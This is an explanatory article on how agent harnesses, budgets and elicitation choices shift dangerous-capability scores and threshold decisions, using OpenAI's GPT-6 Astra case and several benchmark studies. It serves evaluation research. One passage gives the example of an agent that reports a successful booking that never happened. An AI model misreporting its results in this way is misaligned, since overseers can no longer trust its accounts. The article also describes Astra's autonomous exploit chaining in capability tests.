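# What dangerous-capability thresholds measure when scores depend on the agent harness

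## What are a harness, a score and a capability threshold?

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of harmful ability, described in advance, at which an AI developer commits to stated safeguards. These thresholds are the core of frontier safety policies, in which developers such as OpenAI set out the protections their most advanced models need at each level of capability. One threshold may concern help with making biological weapons, and another the ability to break into well-defended computer systems. Evaluators test a new model to judge whether it has reached a threshold, and the scores are part of the evidence.

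Many of these tests used to involve asking the model a question and judging its answer. Models now also work as agents, which run commands, read the results and continue over many steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that performance then depends on the setup around the model as well as on the model. This setup is the harness. It makes thresholds harder to use, because the same model can do well on a test in one harness and badly in another.

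A model is a trained neural network, a large set of numbers (its weights) that turns input text into output text. By itself it cannot open a file or run a program. The harness is everything around the model that lets it act on a task: prompts, tools, control loop, memory and retries. A prompt is the text the model receives. A tool is something the model can operate through the harness, such as a command line or a web search. Many papers call the harness a "scaffold". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the agent harness, which lets a model act, from the evaluation harness, which assigns tasks and grades the results. "Harness" on its own means the agent harness.

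The budget is the limit on the tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), attempts, time or money a model may use on a task. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. According to a template safety policy from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, this can include trying several harnesses, training the model to use tools, and reading the records of failed runs to catch simple mistakes.

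### One task, step by step

Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether a model can break into a web server. The evaluator sets up a deliberately flawed server in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and hides a short string of characters on the server. The model succeeds if it finds and submits the string.

The harness first assembles a prompt, which contains much more than the task description, which may be only two sentences long. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the contents of the prompt in Codex, OpenAI's software agent: instructions written for the particular model, a definition of every tool, a note on file permissions and network access, the current folder, and finally the user's request. Whoever builds a harness for the server task also decides what goes into the prompt, such as whether to include a page of advice on attacking web servers.

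The harness then parses the model's output to determine whether it is a final answer, a request to use a tool, or a garbled string that is neither. One harness might treat a misplaced bracket as a failed step, while another might send back an error message so that the model can correct it.

If the model has asked to scan the server for open connections, the harness runs the scan, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again with the longer text. A run can involve hundreds of these rounds. Between them the model keeps no memory of its own, so it knows about earlier steps only what the harness puts back in front of it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, express this in symbols. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the run at step *t*, meaning the full context and any stored memory. The model's output *a*ₜ is a random draw:

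*a*ₜ ~ π( · | *c*(*s*ₜ))

Here π is the model, the only part that uses the weights, and *c* is the harness's rule for choosing what the model sees. The harness then combines *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ and the environment's response into the next state, *s*ₜ₊₁.

The prompt cannot grow indefinitely, because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. Bolin explains that when a conversation in Codex passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a process called compaction. In Inspect, the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compaction starts by default when the window is 90% full, according to its manual. If the shorter version leaves out a password that the model found forty steps earlier, the model has to find it again.

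The harness also determines what happens when something goes wrong and when to stop. Suppose that halfway through the task the model writes that it sees no way into the server, and requests no tool. In Codex, a message without a tool request ends the turn. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* describes how the baseline harness in Inspect instead encourages the model to continue, or to submit if it believes it has finished, and keeps looping until the model submits. That harness allows one attempt by default, but an evaluator can allow more so that the model can try again after a wrong answer. The budget sets an outer limit. An example in UK AISI's manual, for a set of hacking exercises, gives each command 120 seconds and each task about 500,000 tokens.

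The model performs only one step in the run, which is producing output from text that the harness has selected. Zhang and colleagues count the other steps (building the context, parsing, calling tools, retrying, summarising and stopping) as harness decisions. These decisions can determine whether a task gets done at all. In OpenAI's example, a model that never completes a long task in a simple harness may finish it in one that preserves state and retries failed actions.

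### From outcomes to a score

In Anthropic's terminology, each attempt at a task is a trial, and the outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. The outcome can differ from what the model reports. For example, a travel agent built on a model may report a successful booking when the airline's database holds no reservation. A grader, usually code, checks the outcome or the record of the run. In the web server example, the grader only has to compare the submitted string with the hidden one.

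Models vary from run to run, so each task has a probability of success rather than a fixed result. The most common score, pass@1, estimates the chance of solving a task in a single trial, averaged over all tasks in the test. Evaluators also use pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* trials, and the stricter pass^k, the chance that all *k* trials succeed. If trials are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k for a task is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k is *p*ᵏ. An agent that solves a task 75% of the time therefore has both a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42% on that task.

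Which of these matters depends on the use. A company that lets an agent handle refunds needs it to work every time. An attacker may need only one success, so a low success rate on hacking tasks can still be worrying if failed attempts are cheap and go unnoticed. OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluators report the expected cost per successful solve alongside the success rate.

A score depends on the model, the harness, the budget, the set of tasks and the scoring rule, but it is often published with only the names of the model and the test. No settled convention requires the other details to be reported. In early 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

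### From a score to safeguards

A capability threshold is a description in words, and a test score is only indirect evidence of whether a model meets it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Whether it does so depends on who is using the model and what they already have. Solving half of a set of hacking exercises is evidence about this but doesn't settle it.

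OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps between a test score and a finding about a capability threshold more explicitly than most documents of its kind. Automated tests come first and measure stand-ins for the dangerous capability. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a level of performance fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The results go into a report to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a closer look, which might mean attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators. It bases its finding on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, rather than on any single score.

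A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI was still applying the framework that month to GPT-6 Astra, a model then in development. It first announced that preliminary tests could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability, and it tightened its controls without waiting for a final finding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model then scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material before, so it built a new version of the test from 20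 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also tested the model on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and chained them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded from the combined evidence that Astra met the Critical threshold.

Because the model had crossed a capability threshold, OpenAI delayed parts of the work, strengthened its protections and restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities. It still released the model broadly on September 3, alongside its *Safety overview* (2026).

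### Two ways to be wrong

A process like this can miss a dangerous model, which is then released without the protections it needs, or flag a harmless one, which is then restricted with no safety benefit. OpenAI addresses both errors when it asks for tests with "high precision and high recall". Recall is the share of dangerous models that the tests flag, so misses lower it. Precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous, so false alarms lower it.

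Missing a dangerous capability could do far more harm than a false alarm. The harms that OpenAI's framework exists to prevent start at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A false alarm can lead to unnecessary safety checks, and OpenAI concedes that Astra's extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems. That disruption may be justified if a model is dangerous, but it would have no benefit if the model is harmless.

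A lower indicative threshold misses fewer dangerous models but flags more harmless ones. METR's template policy sets these cut-off scores conservatively "to err on the side of safety".

A misleadingly low score is also less likely to be discovered than a misleadingly high one. Experts look more closely at a model that scores above the cut-off, and they can discover that the alarm was false. If a model scores below it, OpenAI's framework lets the advisory group conclude that the capability is absent and recommend no further action. The group can discount a low score from a poor harness, but only if the testers describe the harness to it.

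### The same weights, two scores

Suppose a developer sets an indicative threshold of 50% on a test of 100 hacking tasks. One team of evaluators runs a new model in a plain harness that provides little more than a command line. The harness counts a garbled tool request as a failed step and ends the run when the context window is full. The model solves 38 tasks, so its score is 38%.

Another team uses the same weights, tasks and token budget, and also allows one submission per task. Its harness compacts the history when the context window fills, returns a clear error message when a tool request is garbled, and prompts the model to continue if it stops early. The model solves 61 tasks, for a score of 61%.

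Chance is unlikely to explain the 23-point gap, since with 100 tasks the standard error of each score is about five percentage points, and neither team has miscounted. Yet the developer could close the inquiry if it used the plain harness's 38%, while the fuller harness's 61% would require it to consider whether the model has reached the capability threshold and what safeguards that would require. Averaging the two scores gives 49.5%, just under the line, but that would be the model's expected success rate only for a user who picked between the two harnesses at random, with equal odds.

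A change of budget could open a gap of the same size. If the model had a 38% chance on every task in the plain harness, giving it two independent trials and counting either success would raise the score to 1 − 0.62², or about 62%. (In a real test the gain would be smaller, since some tasks are nearly always solved and others never.)

The developer can't tell from the two scores alone whether 38% is a miss or 61% is a false alarm. If the people it worries about could easily build the fuller harness, 38% understates what they could do with the model. But if the developer chose the 50% line after watching earlier models in the plain harness, a 61% from the fuller one can't be read against that line as intended. Before the developer can say which score counts, it has to decide whether the threshold applies to the weights alone or to the weights together with whatever tools someone might plausibly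 give them.

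## What do safety policies say a threshold is about?

Published safety policies do not make clear whether a threshold applies to the weights alone or to the weights together with a harness. Developers describe what reaches a threshold as a model, a system, a deployment or a team using a model, and they often switch between these within one document. Their rules on elicitation are a better guide to what they mean.

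### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI judged Astra under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025. The framework describes capability thresholds in general as things "an AI system" might do alone or help someone do, but it mostly uses "the model" in the individual thresholds. For example, a model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with what they could do with the tools available in 2021.

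The Critical cyber threshold has two alternative conditions, and only the first mentions tools. A "tool-augmented model" meets the threshold if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help. Zero-day exploits are attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. Alternatively, a "model" meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

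The difference in wording probably matters little. A model's weights can't attack anything without a harness, so the "model" in the alternative condition must have tools too. OpenAI dropped the qualifier when it restated the threshold in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In September it reintroduced a looser one, explaining that Astra met the threshold "with the right tools and access".

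OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement are harder to define for a set of weights alone. A model is High if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. That impact depends partly on the company's internal tools and how well its staff use them. Besides new models, the framework covers "any agentic system" that substantially advances the frontier, and existing models whose conditions of use change significantly, for instance because OpenAI releases the weights. The same weights can therefore need a new assessment.

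OpenAI is more definite about elicitation. Its tests should approximate what the adversary in its threat model could extract from the model. Testers should use the strongest system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the "best presently-available" harnesses. They should also match the access people will have, which means fine-tuning the model (training it further) if OpenAI plans to release the weights. Even then, OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what could emerge in real use, so it undertakes to watch for better techniques and reassess its tests when needed.

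### Anthropic's wording

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. In it, Anthropic refers to "AI systems" and specifies whom they would help. One threshold covers systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

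The threshold for novel weapons describes the actor in more detail. It is met if a well-resourced team could use the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes. Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for what the team could do without the model. A weapons test in a given harness is relevant to this threshold only if such a team could build a similar harness.

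Other thresholds in the policy depend on circumstances that no test of a model could measure. One applies to AI systems that are "highly relied on" and have extensive access to sensitive assets, so an organisation could bring a model closer to the threshold by giving it more access. A developer reaches the threshold for automated research if its models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation.

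In July, Anthropic clarified that this doubling must be in the overall pace of progress. If AI tools sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep progress constant, the condition would not be met. A shortage of chips, for example, could therefore mean that only one of two equally capable models meets the condition. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

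Anthropic also writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but says it can't promise to follow this recommendation alone. The current policy has no specific rule on elicitation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* originally had testers follow fixed figures, such as spending 1% of compute on elicitation, according to the current version's change log. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these with a requirement to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further research would change the results. Version 2.2 (2025) required testers to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements".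 Such enhancements are improvements made after the main training, such as better harnesses.

That wording made the threshold depend partly on a forecast. Testers had to allow for ordinary improvements in harnesses and fine-tuning, and missing a capability was excusable only if the improvement that revealed it was surprising. If they could not make the case that the model was below the threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic would also consider repeating comprehensive testing after six months' worth of elicitation gains had accumulated. It counted these gains in calendar time because it had no measure of how much they added.

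### Google DeepMind and the EU Code

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, as capability levels at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company sets lower alert thresholds on its tests to get warning before a model reaches these levels. It tests the model with a harness and other additions to also assess the systems that people are likely to build from it.

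The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025) helps developers who sign it show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and can add other measures such as estimates of risk. Their elicitation must be at least state of the art, and must match both what the relevant malicious actors could achieve and how people are expected to use the model, including an equivalent harness and tools. Evaluators therefore have two harnesses to match, which may differ greatly. For example, a company's customer-service product might give a model three tools, while an attacker would add a debugger and a command line.

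OpenAI addresses these legal requirements in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

### Three readings of a threshold

A threshold could apply to a property of the weights or of the tested system, or to a prediction of what a specified actor with specified resources could achieve. The policies give some support to each reading. To compare them, let *q*(*w*, *h*, *b*) be the probability that weights *w*, running in harness *h* with budget *b*, accomplish a dangerous task, and let *q*\* be the probability at which safeguards become necessary.

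On the weights reading, a model has reached the threshold if some harness would bring it to *q*\*, whether or not anyone has built that harness:

maxₕ *q*(*w*, *h*, *b*) ≥ *q*\*

Reading a threshold as a claim about the model's weights fits the phrase "the model can" in OpenAI's thresholds. But under this reading, almost any model would reach the threshold if its harness already contained a finished exploit. The reading therefore needs some limit on the budget and a rule about how much of the dangerous work a harness may do. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives such a rule.

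On the system reading, the threshold concerns the weights in the harness *h*₀ and with the budget *b*₀ that the evaluator used:

*q*(*w*, *h*₀, *b*₀) ≥ *q*\*

OpenAI's references to a "covered system" and a "deployment" suggest this reading. Under it, a test can show directly whether the threshold has been crossed, apart from sampling error and doubts about whether the tasks represent the danger.

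The actor reading replaces the evaluator's harness with whatever a particular actor *a* could find or build by date *t*. Call that set of harnesses *H*ₐ(*t*), and the actor's budget *b*ₐ:

max *q*(*w*, *h*, *b*) ≥ *q*\*, for *h* in *H*ₐ(*t*) and *b* ≤ *b*ₐ

When a threshold concerns how much a model helps a person, the evaluator also has to estimate what that person could do without the model. The whole assessment is a prediction, because evaluators can rarely observe the actor.

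The readings often give the same result. Under all of them, a very weak model falls below the threshold and a model that carries out the whole attack in a plain harness exceeds it. They give different results in four harder cases.

| Case | Property of the weights | Property of the tested system | Prediction about an actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better harness appears after release | The model was over the threshold all along | The old finding stands, but the new system needs its own | The model crosses when the actor can get the harness |
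| Someone steals the weights | Nothing changes | Tests of the product may not describe what the thief runs | The thief may have more resources than the expected user |
| The developer sells only a restricted product | The restrictions are irrelevant | The product may be below the threshold | The answer depends on whether the actor can get past the restrictions |
| The model improves its own harness | The improvement counts as the model's ability | The system changes during the test | The actor's own skill matters less |

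Suppose the developer in the earlier example released its model after the 38% result, and a better harness, which yields 61%, became public six months later. On the weights reading, the developer's original finding was wrong, and no finding that a model is below a threshold can be final. That standard is hard to meet when a decision has a deadline. On the actor reading, the finding could have been right on the day of release, provided that it came with a date and an allowance for foreseeable progress. Anthropic's 2025 rule worked roughly like this. The timing matters most for a developer that has published its weights, since it can't recall copies that other people hold, whereas it can add safeguards to a service it runs.

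Someone who steals a model's weights escapes the developer's monitoring, can train away the model's refusals and can build any harness. Reading a threshold as a claim about the weights handles this case well, because a thief gets the capability along with the weights. OpenAI's elicitation rule is less clear. Testers match "the level of expected access", and developers don't expect theft, so someone following the rule literally might never fine-tune a model that was going to stay private. Anthropic deals with theft in its safeguards. For novel weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither use of their products nor theft of their weights will make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anyone able to steal well-guarded weights is unlikely to be a novice, so an evaluator who assumes a novice will underestimate this actor.

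If a threshold applied to the ordinary product, the safeguards could put the model below the threshold that makes them necessary. Restrictions can have a large effect on results. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits without Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives approved defenders more access, and 92% with it. OpenAI avoids the problem by testing with refusals largely removed and assessing the safeguards in a separate report. Anyone who reads a threshold as being about what an actor could do with the model also has to assume that the actor has got past the safeguards. Otherwise, they would confuse what the model can do with how well the developer protects it.

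A model may improve its own harness by writing a missing tool, keeping better notes or dividing a task among copies of itself. If it can do this starting from a basic harness, the evaluator's choice of harness matters less, while the budget and the model's permission to change its environment matter more. A novice who couldn't build a good harness may then get one by asking the model for it. Some of the improvement may also be stored in files and tools outside the weights, so a thief who copied only the weights would have to let the model rebuild them.

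The actor reading best fits these documents' elicitation requirements, since OpenAI, the EU Code and Anthropic's earlier policy all require testers to match an adversary. The weights reading is more useful for deciding how to secure the weights. But a test score directly supports only a claim about the tested system. A claim about an actor also needs an argument about which harnesses that actor could obtain, and evaluators rarely write that argument out.

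### How OpenAI judged Astra

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI expected to revise the document again before any model reached the Critical level. It had not done so when it announced on August 7, 2026, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments but gave no scores.

This provisional finding already affected OpenAI's work. The framework called for a halt to further development at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and continued some of the other work. It also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored.

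OpenAI used scores quite differently in biology and in cybersecurity. For the High threshold in biology, it had four tests with indicative thresholds, most of them based on human experts' performance. Astra refused some questions, so the system card gives each result both unadjusted and adjusted. The adjusted score counts every refusal as a success.

| Biology test | Indicative threshold | Score | Adjusted score |
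|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counted three of the four as above the line and treated Astra as High as a precaution. On the tacit knowledge test, changing only how refusals are scored moves the result across the line. OpenAI calls the adjusted scores a conservative upper bound, but describes its capability evaluations generally as a lower bound. Both descriptions make sense, but they concern different things. The 90% is the most Astra could have scored on those runs if it had never refused, and a better prompt or harness might have produced better runs. The figure therefore doesn't set an upper or lower limit on what a determined user could get from the model.

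For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI used four other tests. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all of them, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. In one test, Astra predicted how well variants of a virus shell would package. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, below the cut-off of 0.600. The other three tests were new. OpenAI calls setting a threshold for each "difficult", and it based its preliminary cut-offs partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. This negative finding about a very severe risk therefore relied heavily on scores, and on cut-offs that OpenAI expects to change.

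In cybersecurity, the system card gives no indicative thresholds. Its automated tests mostly show how far Astra surpassed GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High. On a set of 22 challenges based on the kinds of systems OpenAI uses internally, Astra broke 10 targets and Sol broke one. Without a cut-off, even this big improvement can't show where Critical begins.

ExploitBench was even less informative about the threshold. It has 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and a model earns full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts ends with it running code of its choice. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled from a later year. OpenAI had been worried about this kind of prior exposure.

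The expert-led tests came much closer to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and common research tools, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer its work. The model ran in the standard Codex harness at a setting called Ultra, with web access and up to 64 subagents (helper agents that work on parts of the task). After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser. The experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release. That took 12 more hours. Astra also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

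These successes are strong evidence because they show that the model can do the task with a standard harness, which other people could plausibly have. Failures would have been weaker evidence, since a different harness might have worked. But OpenAI's threshold requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, and the experts tested two, so a claim about many systems also requires judgement and other evidence.

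Some of that evidence is mixed. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest class. Most of the medium and hard challenges also remained unsolved, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

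Differences in the targets may explain why OpenAI's experts saw attacks succeed on hardened systems and Irregular did not. The conditions also differed, because Irregular tested without public internet access. OpenAI's system card does not describe Irregular's harness or budget, so readers can't separate the effect of the targets from that of the setup.

### A trigger for judgement?

One response to these difficulties is that a threshold was always meant to prompt action rather than to be a measurement. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic called it "a trigger" for moving to stronger safeguards. OpenAI likewise uses "holistic judgment", informed by indicative results, to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. On this view, the exact meaning of a threshold matters less than whether it makes a company stop and examine a model in time. With Astra, for example, OpenAI tightened its controls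 more than three weeks before it reached a firm conclusion.

Tying a decision to fixed tests also has practical drawbacks. When Anthropic gave up prespecified evaluations in 2024, it said that they might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench supports that argument, because Astra may have partly memorized the test and a rule based only on ExploitBench would have treated the score as decisive.

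Judgement still rests on scores. OpenAI can end an inquiry if automated scores are low, and such scores were the main basis for the finding that Astra was not Critical in biology. Expert assessments also depend on the harness and budget used. If the harness had lost its record of the work ten hours into Astra's 29-hour attack, the experts might have reported a failure.

The reply seems right, though it does not show that a fixed cut-off would do better. Experts can allow for a weak harness, a leaked test or an unrealistic target. But to allow for a weak harness, they need to know roughly how many points a better one would have added, and OpenAI's warning that its results are lower bounds gives only the direction of the error.

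## How much do scores change when only the harness, prompt or tools change?

On ordinary agent tasks such as web research, software repair and customer service, changing only the harness has moved a model's score by between zero and almost 48 percentage points. The size of the change depends on the model, the test and the two harnesses compared, and faults in the experiments account for part of some published gaps. These tasks are harmless, but the harnesses are similar to those used in tests of dangerous capabilities.

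### Three harnesses on GAIA

GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered predictions and then ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA's 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, with three attempts at each.

In the ReAct harness, the model alternates between reasoning and acting in a single loop. In planner-actor-rater, the same model plays three roles, writing a plan, carrying it out, and then reviewing the answer, which it can send back for more work. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without using tools, then receives a fresh prompt to carry it out. The table gives the Level 2 scores. Figures in brackets exclude attempts that ended because of a software fault.

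| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% (50.7%) | 22.5% (24.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% (74.4%) | 59.7% (71.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% (83.7%) | 65.5% (82.4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Starace's headline result is a 28-point gap for Opus, which scored 55.8% in ReAct and 83.7% in planner-actor-rater. Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own software library did not recognise. This ended 314 attempts, all by Claude models in the two planning harnesses. The 83.7% figure depends on how one treats these failures.

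Starace therefore analysed three slices of the data. The "primary" slice keeps every attempt and counts failed ones as wrong answers, which gives Opus a gap of 14 points. The "robust" slice drops the 314 faulty attempts, and the gap is 28 points. The "intersection" slice keeps only questions on which every model completed at least one attempt in every harness, and the gap is again 14 points.

Opus lost 43 of its 258 planner-actor-rater attempts to the fault. Without the fault, the gap would have been 14 points if all 43 had failed and 31 points if all had succeeded. The 28-point figure assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. That figure may be too high, because the fault tended to occur after the harness had trimmed web addresses from a long history, and long runs are more likely on hard questions.

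The harnesses also differed in their tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the planning harnesses had a search tool and a text editor instead, so comparisons with ReAct mix the effect of planning with the effect of the tools. Opus's scores in the two planning harnesses, which had identical tools, differed by only 4 points, or 1 point without the faulty attempts. The 28-point difference therefore suggests that replacing a whole harness can change scores a great deal, but it doesn't show which part of the harness caused the change.

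Other models still show large effects when the tools are equal. Haiku scored 20 points lower in planner-then-executor than in planner-actor-rater, while Gemini scored 11 points higher. An evaluator could not have used the effect on one of these models to predict even the direction of the effect on the other.

Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness. At Level 1, excluding the faulty attempts, the gap between the best and worst harness shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the strongest of the three. But at Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, and Starace rejected the prediction.

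But that rejection depends on the ReAct results. Between the two planning harnesses, the Level 2 gaps were 26, 3.5 and 1, which is the predicted order. Opus may have done poorly in ReAct because it lacked a separate plan or had the wrong tools. Either way, it scored far below its best in an unmodified baseline from UK AISI's test library, so an evaluator can't assume that a strong model will make up for a weak harness. Starace also switched off extended reasoning for every model to control costs, so the gaps may differ when models reason at length.

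### Coding agents

Changing the harness can change a coding agent's token use far more than its score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, such as fixing bugs and building software. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in one harness and 50% in the other two. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in one and 46% in the other two. But both models used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task in the OpenCode harness as in Goose.

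The scores may be similar partly because Vats and Golev gave all three harnesses nearly the same instructions, including a shared guide to debugging and testing. The harnesses differed mainly in their tools, context handling and retries. The models also failed differently in each harness. They tended to stop when stuck in Goose, more often submitted wrong solutions or ran out of turns in OpenHands, and more often ran out of time in OpenCode. A longer time limit can therefore affect two harnesses quite differently even if their current scores are the same.

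Vats and Golev acknowledge that the harnesses may count tokens differently, which could explain some of the 40-fold gap. Goose's total is roughly 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for a loop in which each turn normally includes the earlier ones.

They also quote a comparison from the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench 2.0, another set of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% with 256.9 million input tokens in one harness and 57.8% with 3.9 million in another. If those token counts are matched to the right scores, the higher-scoring harness used about a sixty-fifth of the input, so more tokens don't guarantee a better score when the harness changes too.

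Zhang and colleagues found larger score differences among three harnesses they built to differ in quality. The minimal harness had no retries and kept the whole history. The middle one compressed the history, offered fewer tools and returned clearer error messages. The full one added self-checks and could return to an earlier state when something went wrong. They tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real software projects, with two runs per task.

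Moving from the minimal to the full harness raised GLM's score by 13 points and the other two models' scores by 8.5 each. The models used fewer tokens in the full harness, so greater token use does not explain the gain. Within any one harness, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the harness often matters more than the model when models are comparable. Their design made that result likely, because they chose three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and three harnesses of deliberately different quality. A weaker model or more closely matched harnesses could have reversed the result. The gains are still useful evidence, because all three models improved at both steps up in harness quality, in both runs.

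### The largest swings

The biggest score gaps come from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a public comparison of agents on nine tests. Its original release covered 21,730 attempts with nine models. For three tests, Kapoor and colleagues built a general-purpose harness to compare with task-specific ones. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the task-specific harness was SWE-Agent, which has a command interface made for finding and editing code. It scored higher than the general-purpose harness in 11 of 12 comparisons.

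Zhang and colleagues highlight the leaderboard's largest differences on those 50 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent and 34% in the general harness. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini's two scores were nearly 48 points apart. Someone who tested GPT-5 only in the general harness would think it could repair very little software.

But a raw gap on a leaderboard can also come from the grader. On the leaderboard's airline customer-service test, the general harness scored 13 points lower than a specialised one on tasks that involved the reservation database. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced this gap to how conversations ended. The grader runs only after a formal ending, and the general harness often sent a closing message and quit without one. The grader therefore scored only 51% of the general harness's conversations, against 98% of the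 specialised harness's, and the leaderboard recorded the ungraded conversations as failures.

Liu replayed the saved actions and graded every conversation by the same rule. The general harness's score rose from 30% to 43%, closing the 13-point gap. Most of the gain came from tasks that required only looking something up, which the grader passes whenever the database is unchanged. But in 23 of the conversations stored as failures, the agent had correctly completed a task that required changing a reservation. The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced the error and added a warning but have not changed the archived scores.

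The harness caused those low scores by ending conversations in a way that the grader did not expect, so the scores did not accurately reflect what the agent had done. The same error could occur in a hacking test if a model broke into the server but its harness closed before submitting the hidden string. Liu's correction applies only to the airline test, so it does not reduce the swings on software tasks.

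### Prompts and answer formats

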